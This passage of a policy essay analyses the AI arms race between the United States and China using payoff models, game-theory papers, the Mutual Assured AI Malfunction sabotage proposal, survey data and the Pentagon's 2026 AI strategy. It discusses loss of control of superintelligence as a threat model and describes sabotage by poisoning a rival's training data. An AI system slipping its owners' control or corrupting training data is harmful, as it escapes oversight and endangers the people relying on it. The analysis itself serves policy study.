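If B holds back, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 − *D* from racing, so restraint is better when *D* exceeds 1. If B races, A loses *D* either way, getting −*D* from restraint and 2 − *D* from racing, so racing is better by 2 however large *D* is.

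Let *p* again be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Restraint is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*)*D* to A on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − *D*. Restraint is better when *p* is greater than 2/(1 + *D*). A therefore has to be more than 50% sure that B will hold back if *D* is 3, and more than 20% sure if *D* is 9. A needs less trust in B when the disaster would be worse, but it always needs some.

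If a large enough loss would fall only on the country that races, restraint is that country's best choice whatever its rival does. An expert working alone can therefore change a government's conduct by showing it that its own weapons will fail badly enough. An expert who warns of a shared disaster must also give the government reason to trust its rival. Rendall and his colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has a better chance of finding a partner in restraint than many in Washington suppose, but American leaders would have to believe this to act on it.

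The table assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. But two hurried projects might be more likely than one to end in disaster, in which case A would reduce the danger by holding back even while B raced. If entering the race added more than 2 to A's own expected loss, A would do better to stay out.

### What models of the race find

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for safety. Racing improves a country's chance of getting there first, but a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. A safe win is worth 1, and when the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. If the winner loses control, both countries lose *C*.

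Suppose the countries are equally capable and there is moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build the system. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 68%. Under the model's formulas, a country should pause if its rival pauses once *C* exceeds about 0.76. Once *C* exceeds about 2.2, it should pause even if its rival races, because it still has a 32% chance of winning safely and its pause makes a reckless victory less likely.

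Halving the uncertainty in the model makes the advantage from racing more dependable and raises the two thresholds to about 1.6 and 8.9. Confidence about how to build superintelligence therefore makes restraint harder. Restraint is easier when the prize for winning is smaller, because a country loses less by coming second.

The result when the rival races depends on the model's definition of a pause. A country that pauses in the model can still win, so it has not really stopped. If pausing removed any chance of winning, racing against a racing rival would be better than pausing by 0.425 however large *C* was, as in the table with a shared loss. The model therefore supports slow, careful development better than it supports the moratorium in the paper's title. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns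 for a prohibition.

*Racing to the Precipice*, an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes several teams competing to build a powerful AI, each of which can gain speed by giving up safety. Surprisingly, the danger in the model increases as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that discovers it is only slightly behind knows it could win by giving up a little safety, and a leader that discovers how close the others are has reason to do the same.

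This complicates the usual advice that rivals should be more open. Evidence that a rival has stopped work can increase trust, but evidence that it is merely behind could encourage both sides to take more risks. An inspection system, or an incident channel like the one the United States and China announced in September 2026, might provide both kinds of evidence. Roussel and his colleagues expect that, in their model, uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a pause more stable, though they have not tested this.

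Other models account for what happens during the race. According to Roussel and his colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes the returns that countries earn before anyone reaches the goal. A government that profits from each new system has a reason to continue even if it doubts that the final prize exists. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. None of these models can measure governments' own estimates of the loss.

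### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission that told the American government in 2021 to adopt military AI faster; and Alexandr Wang, who at the time ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI companies and the Pentagon. They argue that a country close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether or not it kept control of the system, so the rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and it does not rely on trust between rivals.

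A rival could first spy, then secretly corrupt the data or the training process so that the system performed badly. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks and his colleagues say that no current defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to leave data centres vulnerable, much as the ABM Treaty left cities open to missiles.

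Sabotage would hurt the country that raced, so the threat of it could lead that country to hold back even if it trusted no one. Suppose a rival had a 60% chance of wrecking A's project and leaving A with nothing. Racing alone would then be worth 1.6 to A instead of 4, which is less than mutual restraint would be worth. A's leaders would have reason to hold back even if they didn't think superintelligence was dangerous, as long as they believed their rival thought so and could act on it.

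Hendrycks and his colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work. They say that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, and that without verification each side would suspect the other and carry on. Katzke and Futerman think that weak verification could be enough. The two groups disagree partly because they assume different things about what leaders fear most. Katzke and Futerman suppose that leaders would strongly prefer mutual restraint to winning. Hendrycks and his colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think that officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

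Rendall and his colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would be credible. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction would be unlikely to take that risk. They might take it if a rival's system was visibly and rapidly improving itself, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But a threat that becomes credible only near the end of a race does little to slow the race before then, and could lead to war if it failed to deter.

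The threat also applies only to attempts at dominance. Hendrycks and his colleagues call AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength and recommend integrating AI carefully into command and control. They also want governments to develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, which could start another competition. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) share the concern about strategic disaster but don't propose restricting the pace of progress. They would rather make the United States resilient enough to survive whatever happens.

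### Whether the warnings persuade anyone

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults, who read that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in powerful AI systems, including autonomous weapons. Some respondents, chosen at random, also read a nationalist argument for staying ahead, a warning about the risk of war or an appeal to common humanity. On average, respondents weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work with China to avoid an arms race. The messages did little to change their answers.

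Many respondents evidently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating, so warning them about an arms race did not necessarily turn them against weapons. Public concern about AI has since become widespread. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a Pew survey of February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Most of them were probably thinking about AI in general, though, and a voter who wants slower progress on chatbots may still want faster progress on drones.

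Officials may be harder to persuade than the public. Scharre told TIME that his concern about accidents was a minority view among national security specialists, who tend to prioritize staying ahead of competitors. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war. The players seem to have understood how high the stakes were, and that did not make them cautious. But a game cannot show what real leaders would do with their countries at risk.

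The warnings may even encourage racing. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if nobody was seriously racing, because it discourages careful debate and cooperation on safety. The next year Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, said in a televised debate that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China" (Foreign Policy, 2019).

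Experts who want restraint often use the same language, as AI researchers did in their 2015 letter against autonomous weapons. To explain the danger of superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman have to describe a machine that could defeat any army. A general may pay more attention to what that machine could do for his country than to the difficulty of controlling it. Scharre's argument carries less of this risk because states have little reason to want a weapon that doesn't work.

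### The Pentagon's answer in January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior commanders a new AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The strategy was headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). It was the Pentagon's third AI strategy in four years and set up seven "pace-setting projects", according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what its users intend.

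Hegseth therefore knew of the argument that AI might fail its owner, and rejected it. In the terms of the payoff table, he accepted that racing had a downside but thought that falling behind would be worse. More evidence that AI systems are imperfect would probably not change his mind, because he has already conceded that they are. An expert would have to show him that the failures would be worse than losing the lead.

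Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon's strategy for treating delays and safeguards as liabilities and measuring success by how fast the armed forces adopt AI. The Navy later put speed ahead of alignment in its own strategy too, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy made this part of a "Wartime Approach", in which officials weigh risks as if the country were already at war.

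Earlier administrations took reliability more seriously, at least in their stated policies. In its 2018 strategy, the Pentagon called for AI that was "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure". In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, ordered a new framework for testing AI systems. These officials responded to the warnings by promising better tests, and they kept adopting the technology. The tests might have delayed particular weapons, but their purpose was to make military AI dependable enough to use widely.

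This history weakens Roussel and his colleagues' claim that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety in October 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the next month, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. But one election changed how the American government weighed the danger. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and his own order, which Hegseth quoted in the new strategy, made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI.

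American officials also have practical reasons not to call AI unreliable. Scharre points out that people trying to make a slow bureaucracy adopt a technology don't want to describe it as immature. They may also fear that engineers who hear about the risks will refuse to work with the armed forces. Experts inside the Pentagon who share Scharre's concerns may therefore get little public support from their superiors.

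Officials have been more willing to recommend making this argument to other countries. Schmidt's commission expected Russia and China to test their AI systems less than the United States would before fielding them. It wanted the United States to stress to them that unsafe systems could accidentally start or widen a war. The advice was sensible, but Chinese leaders would have more reason to believe the warning if the United States were visibly delaying its own weapons because of the same risk.

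Chinese military writers have raised similar concerns. Some have imagined a "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat becomes too fast for people to follow. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found many specialists worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. They mostly treated these as obstacles for China to overcome. The armed forces of both countries have therefore heard that AI is unreliable, and have usually responded by trying to improve it.

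### When the systems improve

A government warned that a weapon is unreliable learns what to fix. If engineers bring the expected harm from a country's own racing below 1, a government that was willing to hold back along with its rival will race instead. Experts who had argued only that the weapon was unreliable would then have no argument left. Meselson avoided this problem in 1969 by adding that a country with nuclear weapons did not need germ weapons, however well they worked.

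In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared successful and failed attempts to limit weapons. They concluded that success depends on whether countries want a limit and whether they can make one work. Countries are more likely to want a limit if a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses might be possible. By this reasoning, unreliability strengthens the case for a limit by reducing a weapon's military value, but only until engineers fix the problem. People who find the weapon horrible may still find it horrible once it works.

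Officials may also stop worrying about reliability before the systems are reliable. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main platform for generative AI, had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026. They use it for tasks ranging from routine office work to planning combat operations. Someone who has used a chatbot for months without serious trouble may trust similar technology in a weapon, although drafting memos is a poor test of how it behaves under attack.

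### Accidents that better machines would not prevent

Some failures would remain even if every machine worked as its makers intended. Scharre compares automated warfare with financial markets, where trading programs react to one another in milliseconds. These reactions can cause a "flash crash", in which prices plunge within minutes even though no program has malfunctioned. Armed forces that automate their responses could escalate a fight in the same way before any commander understood what was happening. Faster or more capable systems could make this worse.

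Tests can show that a system copes with known tricks, but an enemy will look for new ones. Rendall and his colleagues cite extensive evidence that people can manipulate even the most advanced AI models. Reliability in war therefore depends partly on the enemy's ingenuity, which engineers cannot control.

Experts can go on making these arguments as the technology improves, but the arguments may not give both governments a reason to hold back. Suppose that the worst accidents happen only when two automated forces meet, so that each side loses an additional amount, *I*, only if both race. If *I* is greater than 2, a government does better to hold back when its rival races. But when its rival holds back, it still gets 4 from racing and only 3 from restraint. Each side then wants to automate first and leave the other to be careful, as in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards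 each other and the one who swerves loses.

The danger of interaction is therefore a poor reason for one country to slow down alone, because a slower force might lose. In 2016, a year before he set up Project Maven, Robert Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' fully automated weapons made decisions faster, even bad ones.

The United States and China would both benefit from a rule that kept their machines from escalating a fight on their own. Scharre told Rodriguez that armed forces need something similar to the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Regulators can impose circuit breakers on every trader in a market, but the two countries would have to agree on theirs, and each would have to trust that the other's weapons would stop.
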